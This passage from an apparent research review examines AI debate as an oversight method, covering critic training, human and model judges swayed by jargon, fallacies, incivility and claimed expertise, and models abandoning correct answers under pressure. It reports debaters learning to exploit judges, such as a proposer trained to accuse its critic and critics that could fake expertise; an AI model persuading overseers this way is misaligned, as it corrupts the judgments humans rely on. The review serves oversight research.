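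Wells and colleagues attribute the spurious objections to two of their rules, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects an answer and give it the last word. DeepMind's main debate set-up also had both rules, so they can't be the whole explanation. The word limit is a more likely reason for the difference, because DeepMind's own critic won almost every debate when there was no word limit. But the teams also used different models, judges and problems, and nobody has yet changed these one at a time.

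### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment asked whether training the critic is useful at all. The team used best-of-*n*, a cheaper substitute for full training runs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then scored each debate based on the probability it assigned to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

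The team could then calculate what would happen if the proposer always submitted the best-scoring answer out of *n* random picks from the pool. If there are *N* answers, ranked from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best, the chance of submitting the one with rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 answers and ten random picks, the top-ranked answer has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single pick. The same method can select the critiques that lower the proposer's score the most. A higher *n* makes selection stronger, so the team could strengthen each side separately without changing the model.

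When the proposer faced the judge alone on programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval made answers win more often but lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Selecting the strongest critiques barely changed the proposer's accuracy further on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. According to a follow-up analysis in the comments, having several critiques helped mainly because averaging their scores gave a more reliable estimate of each answer's quality. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

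The average combines questions with different results. Selection helped on five of the ten programming questions, where stronger critics were better at finding an input that broke the program. On another question, even the strongest critics could not find such an input, and selection made the results worse.

In one of the successful cases, a program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a branching network. The critic tried a network with a centre and two endpoints. The program gave 6, and the critic said the correct answer was 4. The judge sided with the critic, but both answers were wrong. The first move from the centre reaches one endpoint, and each further trip through the centre takes two moves and has a 50% chance of reaching the other, so the average is 1 + 4 = 5 moves. A reward based only on the verdict would give this critique full credit.

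Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the proposer and critic together, because training a proposer against a fixed critic did not help in their preliminary experiments. It worked no better than training the proposer with the judge alone, and sometimes worked worse.

Arcadia Alignment's proposer selects from a fixed pool of answers to one question at a time, so it can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next, as a model can during a long training run. A critic that doesn't change might be good enough against light selection but fail once the proposer has had thousands of debates to learn how it responds. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit from a better critic, because its main test covered only 28 questions and its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. The team plans to compare its method with full training runs,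 which would show whether the critic needs training once the proposer starts to exploit it.

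## Human judges and the way AI debaters argue

DeepMind's critic won almost every debate when it could write at length, but its judge was a model. Two studies from October 2026 tested AI debates on people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that people tended to favour a debater that argued manipulatively, whether or not it was right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported that reading a debate helped people correct mistaken answers.

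### Changing how one side argues

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 369 people each judged one debate between two language models about a short detective story. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the story had thought them guilty. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The truthful debater points to marks that a guest's pointed heels could have left in the bedroom carpet, and the other points to the large pockets of a colonel's baggy suit. Each debater set out some facts, argued for its accusation and then rebutted the other's. The judges read the debate but not the story, and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

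The researchers generated a plain debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttal in one of four styles, producing 64 altered debates. One style, "anchoring", keeps treating an early point as the standard for everything that follows. The others use fallacies, technical or legal jargon that adds nothing to the argument, or more words than necessary.

The researchers altered the truthful side's style in half of the debates and the false side's style in the other half. If they had altered only the truthful side's style, a rise in accuracy could have meant either that the style made good evidence easier to understand or that it helped whichever side used it. Testing the style on each side separates these explanations. If people follow a style to wrong answers as readily as to right ones, its influence doesn't depend on correctness.

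To measure that influence, Liu and colleagues modelled the log-odds of choosing the first speaker as

*α* + *βX*

where *X* is 1 if the first speaker has the altered style, −1 if the second speaker has it, and 0 if neither does. With their estimates of 0.448 for *α* and 0.366 for *β*, people choose the first speaker 69% of the time when it has the altered style and 52% of the time when its opponent does. The reported shift is half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

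The model assumes that the style helps both speakers equally, but this is less clear in the raw results. People chose the first speaker in 66.9% of debates when that speaker had the altered style, and in 70.8% of the plain debates. So only the second speaker benefited compared with the plain debates. This may be chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates.

No single style had a statistically significant effect:

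| Altered style | People | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The four estimates are similar, and the experiment was too small to tell whether the styles differ. The effect of length is also hard to interpret, because the longer version gave an extra reason for the accusation, with supporting facts from the story. People may have preferred it for this added content rather than for its length.

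Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on model judges. Six language models judged every altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from styles that had already worked on a model, and jargon added without this selection might have much less effect. But training with a judge also selects for whatever persuades the judge, so the selected debates may be closer to what a trained debater would produce.

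When the researchers altered a debate, they left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the new wording or pointed out a fallacy. A critic that could do so might have reduced the effect, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

### Did the truthful side gain more?

A persuasive style would be less worrying if it helped true claims more than false ones. Khan and colleagues found something similar when they made both debaters more persuasive, but the more persuasive arguments could also contain better evidence, so the result may not be due to style alone.

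The percentages published by Liu and colleagues allow a rough check. Of the 297 people who judged altered debates, 174 chose the altered side and 153 named the culprit. Assume that the truthful side had the altered style for 148 of them and the false side for 149. Let *a* be the number of right verdicts in the first group and *b* the number in the second. Then *a* + *b* = 153. The people who chose the altered side are the *a* people who were right in the first group and the 149 − *b* who were wrong in the second, so *a* + 149 − *b* = 174. This gives *a* = 89 and *b* = 64:

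| Side with the altered style | People who named the culprit |
|---|---|
| Truthful side | about 60% |
| Neither side | 51% |
| False side | about 43% |

The style helped either side by eight or nine points. Overall accuracy was about 51% in both the altered and the plain debates because the researchers had helped the truthful and false sides equally often. There is no sign that the truthful side benefited more, but with so few plain debates, a sizeable difference between the two gains could have gone unnoticed.

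An accuracy of 51% is also no better than guessing between two suspects. The researchers didn't ask people for a verdict before the debate, so the experiment can't show whether the plain debates helped or misled them.

People gained little from noticing the altered style. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported some bias in it, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 88 people correctly identified the altered side. They sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but were no better at naming the culprit. The altered side was right about half the time, so distrusting it meant rejecting good cases as well as bad. Some people may also have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

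People who cited physical evidence for their verdicts, such as the marks in the carpet, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that drawing judges' attention to such evidence might help. But nearly all the explanations that cited physical evidence concerned the two easier stories, so the evidence may not have caused the higher accuracy.

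The same problem affects a result about speaking order. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, the opposite of the last-speaker advantage in earlier experiments. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the stories varied in difficulty, with accuracy ranging from 72% for one about a missing quarterback to 29% for one about a missing briefcase. The researchers would have had to run each story in both speaking orders to separate the effect of order from that of difficulty.

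### What judges already believe

Nobody had an opinion about the fictional necklace before reading the debate, but on real questions judges often start with beliefs that make some arguments sound more plausible than others. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, with 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether factual claims were true, then judged them again after questioning either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters. A general view doesn't settle every such claim, since someone who believes that masks work may still misjudge a claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

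In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people answered questions about ten less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. They first stated a general belief, for instance about whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist, and then chose between two specific statements. In this example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into such flights and decided they were not viable. A person who doubts that supersonic aircraft exist is more likely to choose the second. Some people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, others questioned a single copy as a consultant, and both groups chose again.

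In both studies, debate raised accuracy whatever people believed beforehand:

| Questions and prior belief | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Technology, right general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Technology, wrong general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

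Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate had a larger advantage over consultancy for people with mainstream views (about 15 points) than for sceptics (about 5 points, which was not significant). But debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The difference arose because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate. When these participants began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. Having an opponent in the debate prevented much of this, and mainstream participants gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

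On the technology questions, neither belief group's improvement was statistically significant on its own. People with a wrong general belief improved most, perhaps because they had more mistakes to correct, but they were still wrong more often than right afterwards.

The technology study's main result combines the two groups. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate figure comes from only 92 people. Of the 54 who started with a wrong answer, 19 corrected it, and of the 38 who started with a right one, 4 abandoned it. In the consultancies, 16 of 39 people corrected a wrong answer and 18 of 41 abandoned a right one. A consultant who argued for each side half the time seems to have moved people about as easily in either direction. People's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after a consultancy,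 and from 58 to 68 after a debate.

The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. The 92 people began below 50%, so some would have improved just by replacing one guess with another. Another 232 people read debates of the same kind before taking part in a group discussion, and their gains were smaller. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of about ten points. The final accuracies after debate and consultancy also came from separate groups, and a nine-point difference between groups this small could easily be due to chance.

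Model judges gained less from the same debates. When the researchers didn't assign them a belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models changed little. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second.

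The commercial models already knew most of the answers. The researchers think this is why those models gained less than Khan and colleagues' model judge, which couldn't see the stories. This explanation is weaker for Gemma, because it started with more than a quarter of its answers wrong and still got worse. For small models, the order of the arguments seems to have mattered more than their content.

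### Better verdicts that still reward style

Debate can improve people's verdicts even if they also respond to style. Suppose that people side with the honest debater 58% of the time when both sides argue plainly, and that a persuasive style is worth nine points to whoever uses it. These figures are close to those in the two 2026 studies, though nobody has measured both effects on the same questions. The honest debater would then win this often:

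| | False side argues plainly | False side uses the style |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side argues plainly | 58% | 49% |
| Honest side uses the style | 67% | 58% |

Each debater does nine points better with the style, whatever its opponent does, so training on these verdicts would teach both debaters to use it. If they used it equally well, the effects would cancel out and the judge would still be right 58% of the time, compared with about 48% for people who had not yet read a debate. Debaters would also have an incentive to be honest, since switching from the false answer to the true one would raise a debater's chance of winning from 42% to 58%.

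When only the false side uses the style, the false answer becomes slightly more likely to win, because the honest side starts just eight points above an even chance and the style puts it at a nine-point disadvantage. This imbalance could arise if developers trained an honest debater to avoid fallacies but failed to remove them from a dishonest one. It could also arise early in training if a model found a persuasive style easier to learn than the right answer.

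Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use, so their experiment doesn't show how often training would produce those styles. They suggest that judges complete a checklist about the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict, similar to some proposals for courts. They haven't tested the checklist with AI debates.

### Panels of judges

Several judges might do better than one who is easily swayed. In the technology study, the researchers put people who had separately read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%.

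Voting helps when each judge is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. If each of three judges has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If a persuasive style lowered each judge's chance of being right to 45%, the majority would be right only about 43% of the time, so voting would make the style more effective.

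Weighting votes by confidence has a similar risk. In the technology study, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same analysis, but in the detective debates, the most confident people were right less than half the time.

In one condition, people discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy didn't improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

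The researchers studied discussion in more detail with panels of models. They created panels with a known majority by instructing each judge to hold a right or a wrong general belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the majority. When the panel had to agree, these rates were 54% and 5%. Forcing agreement also reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%, but the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, which may explain much of the fall.

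Judges in the minority didn't give way only when they were wrong:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of identical models, judges with the right view gave way more often than judges with the wrong view, though they tended to be more confident. The difference was not statistically significant for panels of three. The wrong arguments may have been more persuasive, but the models may also have followed the instruction to hold a wrong belief more stubbornly.

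The pattern reversed in the mixed panels, which used five models and gave each judge a different demographic description. The reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, which could be chance. Adding judges made no significant difference to final accuracy.

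The mixed panels were also more accurate before the debate began (61% compared with 51%), so their advantage may come partly from better judges as well as from diversity. The experiment changed the models and the descriptions together, so it can't show which change mattered. The researchers didn't try voting with mixed panels, and no panel faced a debater whose style had been chosen to exploit it. A mixed panel would resist such a debater better only if the same style didn't work on most of its members.

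## Relevance and civility of criticism

In DeepMind's training runs with a weakened judge, the proposer learned to accuse the critic as well as to answer its objections. An accusation may give the judge no evidence about whether the answer is right, and a correct objection can include an insult. Relevance is whether a criticism bears on the truth of a claim or on the speaker's fitness to make it. Civility is whether the critic expresses it respectfully.

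### One criticism written four ways

Suppose someone drives 60 km at 30 km/h, returns at 60 km/h and asks an AI system for the average speed. The system averages the two speeds and answers 45 km/h. A critic could respond in any of these ways:

| | Civil | Uncivil |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | "The trips take two hours and one hour. That is 120 km in three hours, or 40 km/h." | "Only a fool would say 45. The trips take two hours and one hour. That is 120 km in three hours, or 40 km/h." |
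| Irrelevant | "The answer would be easier to read if the result came first." | "What a pathetic answer. It can't even put the result first." |

Both relevant versions contain the same facts, so a judge who cared only about the answer would treat them alike. A relevant objection can still be false. If the critic said that each trip took two hours, the objection would bear directly on the answer but be wrong.

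Remarks about the speaker are harder to classify. "This model gets a third of such problems wrong" is relevant to the model's fitness to answer and gives the judge a reason to check the work. But it doesn't identify a mistake, and it would apply equally to the model's right answers.

A criticism can change how credible the judge finds both its target and the critic. For example, an insult might lower the target's rating from 7 to 6 out of 10 and the critic's from 7 to 5. A researcher who measured only the target's rating would conclude that the insult worked, although the critic lost more. The critic's credibility matters whenever the judge has to take its word for something, such as how a software library behaves.

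### Attacks on political candidates

The political scientists Kim Fridkin and Patrick Kenney have studied relevance and civility as separate features of American campaign advertising. For *The dimensions of negative messages* (2008), they embedded an experiment in a national survey of nearly 700 people. Both features affected how people rated the targeted candidate's character and positions, and how they felt about the candidate.

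*Variability in Citizens' Reactions to Different Types of Negative Campaigns* (Fridkin and Kenney, 2011) combines a survey of 1,045 people in 21 Senate races with data on the advertisements. Their book *Taking Aim at Attack Advertising* (2019) does the same with a 2014 survey. Its chapter *How Negative Campaigning Influences Citizens' Evaluations of Candidates and Likelihood of Voting* reports that negative messages were persuasive when they were both relevant and uncivil, and had the most influence on people with little tolerance for negative campaigning. These findings are correlations from real elections, where campaigns choose whom to attack and how harshly, so some of the targets may already have been unpopular.

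The evidence is less favourable for the attacker. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, quotes a 2007 literature review that found attacks probably lower opinions of the target but usually lower opinions of the attacker even more. The review found no net effect on votes. According to Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows*, later studies have generally confirmed this, and any damage to the target tends to fade and to be limited to certain periods or small groups of voters.

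The two sets of findings are compatible, because a relevant and uncivil attack could damage its target more than other attacks do and still hurt the attacker more. But the balance might differ in an AI debate. In a symmetric debate, a critic who loses the judge's respect may lose the debate, much as a candidate loses votes. A critic facing a proposer, however, wins if the judge rejects the proposer's answer, even if the judge thinks badly of the critic. An insult that damaged both sides equally could therefore help the critic here, provided the judge still listened to the critic's objections.

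### Experts who lose their temper

For *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021) asked 222 prospective teachers in Germany to read a newspaper article in which two education researchers argued about an invented vocabulary program. Everyone read the same arguments, but the uncivil version used different verbs and added adverbs, so that one expert "retorted aggressively" where he replied in the neutral version.

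The table shows the average ratings. The last column is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Neutral | Uncivil | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' expertise (1–7) | 5.06 | 4.79 | 0.27 |
| Experts' integrity (1–7) | 4.76 | 4.05 | 0.65 |
| Experts' benevolence (1–7) | 4.77 | 4.05 | 0.76 |
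| Belief that the conflict was personal (1–7) | 2.45 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Support for using the program (1–100) | 63.0 | 62.2 | 0.04 |

The aggressive wording made people trust the experts less, mainly by making them seem less honest and well-meaning. It had little effect on what people thought of the program, although with groups this small, a shift of about five points could have gone unnoticed.

Both experts were aggressive, and participants rated them together, so the experiment can't separate aggression's effect on the critic from its effect on the target. König and Jucks had earlier varied the language of one scientist in a video of a debate. Tkotz and colleagues report that viewers found the scientist less credible, competent and likeable when he or she spoke aggressively. Aggression therefore seems to hurt the speaker, but neither experiment shows how much it hurts an opponent who stays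 calm.

### Civil comments that helped both sides

Wolfgang and Bhandari (2020), in *Commenter and News Source Credibility*, showed 264 Americans two news stories about scientific research, one on climate change and one on marijuana. Three comments below each story criticised it. The comments were civil or uncivil, and their arguments were strong (citing facts and sources) or weak. Participants then rated the commenters and the news source separately, on a five-point scale, for how believable, accurate, trustworthy, reliable and unbiased they seemed.

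Civil comments earned higher ratings than uncivil ones for the commenters, but also for the news source they were criticising. Strong arguments had the same double effect. Since the researchers found no significant interaction between strength and civility, their estimates can be added together. Compared with weak and uncivil comments, the other combinations changed the ratings by about this much:

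| Comments | Critic (commenters) | Target (news source) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, uncivil | +0.34 | +0.21 |
| Weak, civil | +0.37 | +0.34 |
| Strong, civil | +0.71 | +0.55 |

The target therefore did worst when the criticism was both weak and rude. Fridkin and Kenney also found that incivility hurts the target, but in their work more relevant attacks did more damage, whereas here better-argued ones did less. Relevance differs from strength, since a comment can be on topic without offering evidence. Thoughtful criticism may also make the whole page look more respectable when a news site hosts its readers' comments, whereas a candidate gets no credit for the quality of an opponent's advertisements.

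Wolfgang and Bhandari's experiment can't show whether critical comments improve opinions of a news source, as they suggest, because every participant saw critical comments. The news source might have scored higher with no comments. They also suggest that strong arguments offset some of the harm from incivility, because argument strength had a statistically significant effect on the commenters' ratings only when the comments were uncivil. But the estimated effects were similar, at 0.38 points for uncivil comments and about 0.30 for civil ones, and the effect for civil comments narrowly missed significance.

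If a judge has to choose between two sides, the gap between their ratings matters more than either rating alone. Civility raised the critic's rating by only 0.03 points more than the target's, and argument strength raised it by 0.13 points more. Neither difference was significant. A polite critic might therefore make the whole debate look more trustworthy without becoming more likely to win.

### Does rudeness change people's minds?

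Credibility ratings are also an imperfect guide to verdicts. *Uncivil yet persuasive?* (Vargiu, Nai and Valli, 2024) measured opinions directly. It asked 1,340 people in Switzerland and about 1,800 in the United States for their views on a controversial issue before and after showing them an argument for one side. The argument stayed the same, but its introduction either acknowledged that others might disagree or dismissed opposing views with contempt.

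The rudeness was clearly noticeable, but overall the rude versions were about as persuasive as the polite ones. In the American study, the difference in persuasiveness was only *d* = 0.04. In the Swiss study, rudeness slightly weakened messages that people already agreed with (*d* = 0.12), but this did not happen in the American one.

Averages like these can hide opposite reactions. In the United States, though not in Switzerland, uncivil messages were more persuasive to people with strong populist attitudes. Both studies also gave weak evidence that rudeness worked better on people who scored high on psychopathy, a personality trait marked by a lack of remorse. If judges differ in the same way, an insulting critic could win over some and put off others, with little change in the average verdict.

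Both this experiment and the one with prospective teachers suggest that rudeness affects people's opinion of the speaker more than their opinion of the issue. This would be reassuring for debate, where the judge decides on the answer, but it may not carry over. The rude messages in the study by Vargiu and colleagues dismissed opposing views in general, and most of the issues were policy questions that people could decide for themselves. A judge who can't check a technical claim may have to rely more on which speaker seems trustworthy.

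### Attacking the motive or the method

An attack can be perfectly civil and still concern the researcher instead of the research. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Attacking science on social media*, compared four attacks of this sort in two studies, with 144 and 160 participants, most of them students in Germany. Participants saw Facebook posts that reported a scientific claim about homeopathy, genetically modified food, crime by refugees or childhood vaccination. Under each post, one critical comment was legible. For homeopathy, the comments made these points:

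- Many of the researchers are unfamiliar with homeopathy (incompetence).
- Many of them get grants from the pharmaceutical industry (motive).
- Homeopathy uses different methods from conventional medicine (research method).
- Homeopathy is a broad and complex field (complexity).

Each commenter concluded that nobody could take the study seriously. The commenters were ordinary users in the first study and scientists with doctorates in the second.

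In both studies, people agreed most with the comment about complexity and least with the one about incompetence. They rated the researchers' integrity lowest after comments attacking the researchers' motives, though in each study this rating differed significantly from that for only one other type of comment. The type of comment did not significantly affect ratings of the researchers' expertise or how far people agreed with the claim itself.

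The claim's credibility depended on the type of comment only when the commenters were scientists. In that case, the comment about complexity reduced credibility the most. The objection that "the subject is too complex for such a claim" sounds relevant but contains nothing to check, and an AI critic could raise it against almost any answer without reading it.

Prior attitudes predicted the claim's credibility far better than the type of comment did. Adding prior attitudes to the statistical model improved its fit by about 165 and 163 units of χ² in the two studies, while adding the type of comment improved it by about 5 and 9. Since everyone saw some criticism, the studies show which attacks did more damage than others, but not how much damage any of them did. They also measured only whether people agreed with the comment, not how they viewed the commenter.

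Some personal attacks may reduce agreement with a claim as much as a real flaw in the research does. Gierth and Bromme describe a 2018 experiment by the psychologist Ralph Barnes and colleagues that presented each criticism as a fact. Learning that a scientist had a conflict of interest, or had committed misconduct in unrelated work, lowered agreement with the claim about as much as learning that the study had no control group. Criticizing the scientist's education or saying the scientist had a reputation for sloppiness had no effect.

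People had some reason to be suspicious of a scientist who had cheated before. But if a judge reacts this way, a critic can win without finding a flaw. The equivalent charge against an AI proposer is that its training rewards it for persuading the judge. That is true of every proposer trained on a judge's verdicts, whether its answer is right or wrong, so it justifies general caution but doesn't help the judge decide a particular case.

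### How models respond to character attacks

When someone attacks a speaker's character, the speaker can answer the charge or attack back. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, explain why attacking back can work with a simple model of how an audience treats an argument:

acceptance = logical status × speaker's credibility

Credibility is either 1 or 0. If an attack reduces a speaker's credibility to 0, the audience rejects the speaker's argument, however good it is. Suppose a candidate's opponent claims that she lacks the stamina to be president. She can offer evidence against the claim, such as how much she travelled in her last job, or she can call her opponent a corrupt liar. The insult is irrelevant to her stamina, but if the audience believes it, they will reject the opponent's claim.

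The researchers took 97 character attacks from US presidential debates and had five language models reply to them, either as generic debaters or as the attacked candidate. They sorted the replies into rebuttals, which give evidence against the charge; undercutters, which deny that the charge supports the attacker's conclusion; and counterattacks, which target the attacker's character.

| | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
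|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models playing the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. As generic debaters, GPT-4.1 mini counterattacked 3% of the time and Gemini 3.0 Pro 24%. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. A human expert, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 sorted the replies, and the two models had written some of them.

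Gajewska and colleagues regard the shortage of counterattacks as a weakness and attribute it to safety training, although they didn't compare models with and without such training. In a protocol for checking answers, this shortage would be a strength, since a rebuttal gives the judge something to check and a counterattack usually doesn't. However, the models weren't rewarded for winning. DeepMind's proposer learned to make accusations, which suggests that training could make counterattacks more common. The benchmark also had no audience, so it doesn't show whether counterattacks restored the target's credibility, damaged the critic's, or would have swayed a judge.

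### Models that give way to a rebuttal

A model can also abandon its answer when challenged. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. In a follow-up user message, they told one model that the other's answer was correct, and recorded whether it switched. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, and chose the questions so that each model's first answer was right about half the time. Whenever the first answer was wrong, the challenge gave the right one.

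They wrote the challenges in several styles. For comparison, they also showed the model both answers side by side and asked it to pick the more accurate one. The averages for the side-by-side test are calculated from the results for the individual models:

| How the model saw the other answer | Switched when its first answer was right | Switched when its first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 31% | 56% |
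| Formal challenge with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Formal challenge with the answer only | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

The blunt statement in the last row was by far the most persuasive, although it gave no reasons. Models abandoned three quarters of their correct answers in response to it. They did better when they compared the same two answers as judges.

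Tone may not be the whole explanation, because the formal challenges also asked the model to take its earlier analysis into account, while the casual ones didn't. A model may also have read "The answer should be C" as an instruction from the user. None of the challenges was rude, so Kim and Khashabi's comparison of casual and formal wording doesn't test the effect of incivility.

The side-by-side test is closer to a judge's task, and the models faced no conversational pressure in it. The follow-up messages are more informative about the proposer. A proposer that responds to a critic's blunt denial as it would to a user's may concede a right answer, and the judge would then not see a proper defence of it. No third party judged these exchanges, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have affected either side's credibility with a judge.

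### The same objection from an expert

A bare assertion might sway a model more when it comes from a supposed expert. Tang and Lin (2026) tested this in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, using 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, each with an excerpt containing the evidence. A model answered once, then reconsidered its answer in three separate versions of the conversation: with no opponent, after "another assistant" disagreed, and after an assistant "specialized in the domain" disagreed. The opponents gave the opposite answer but no reasons.

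Changing an answer helps only if the model mostly changes wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model abandons, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *b* − *a* × *h*

This is positive only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If 90% of the first answers are right, the model must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as to change a right one.

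One of their tests, in which an expert opponent also gave an argument, shows how demanding this is. GPT-4o mini corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers and abandoned only 27.7% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 19.7 percentage points because 91.8% of its first answers had been right.

By the same formula, and at the rates in Kim and Khashabi's table, when the challenge is "The answer should be C", switching raises accuracy only if fewer than 55% of the first answers are right. When the model acts as a judge, the threshold is 64%. Both thresholds assume that the rates would stay the same for models with different accuracy, which may not be true.

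In the main experiment by Tang and Lin, disagreement from an expert lowered the accuracy of all five models, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. Much of this came from the disagreement itself. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the expert label had these effects, in percentage points:

| Model | Change in answers reversed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
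| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

The prompts in this experiment also contained different amounts of filler text, so the researchers ran another test in which they kept the same two-sentence argument and changed only the description of its source. The expert label raised the share of reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points for three commercial models. For four newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.3. Newer models may therefore be less affected by the expert label, but the comparison is rough because the researchers tested them separately and on at most 250 questions.

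Models also responded to information about the source's reliability. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 7.8% of its answers when the source was described as an expert, but only 1.4% when the description added that the expert might be wrong. Considering reliability is reasonable if the description is true, because expertise is relevant to how much a speaker should be trusted. But the experimenters wrote these descriptions, and a critic trained to win might claim expertise it doesn't have.

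The cleaner test is fairly close to a judge's task, because the prompt didn't present the first answer as something the model had just said. But the model still received input from only one source, and no proposer defended the original answer. The researchers recorded the model's decisions, not its assessment of the expert's credibility. They also varied the source's status while keeping its tone neutral, so the results provide little evidence about civility.

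One possible safeguard is to tell the model to revise its answer only if the excerpt supports the change. When the opponent disagreed without giving an argument, three commercial models abandoned 76 right answers with this instruction, down from 171 without it. The instruction helped less when the opponent gave an argument, as a critic in a debate would.

### Tone and the strictness of a judge

Rudeness might also affect how strictly a model judges. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, asked eight models to grade passages from 0 to 3 for "relevance", which here means how well a passage answers a search query, not whether a criticism is relevant. The grading rules stayed the same, while the surrounding instructions ranged from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to extremely deferential.

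They measured how well each model agreed with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a clear pattern, with kappa rising from 0.430 under neutral instructions to about 0.484 under either very rude or very deferential ones. For the other models, the most extreme tones changed kappa by at most 0.023, apart from a drop of 0.047 for Gemini 3.5 Flash that came from one wording.

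Zhang and Li don't think that DeepSeek V4 Flash became better at telling good passages from bad. With neutral instructions, it gave higher grades than people did, and both extremes of tone made it stricter, which brought it closer to them. Their measure of this is

*A* = |*Δ* + *D*| − |*Δ*|

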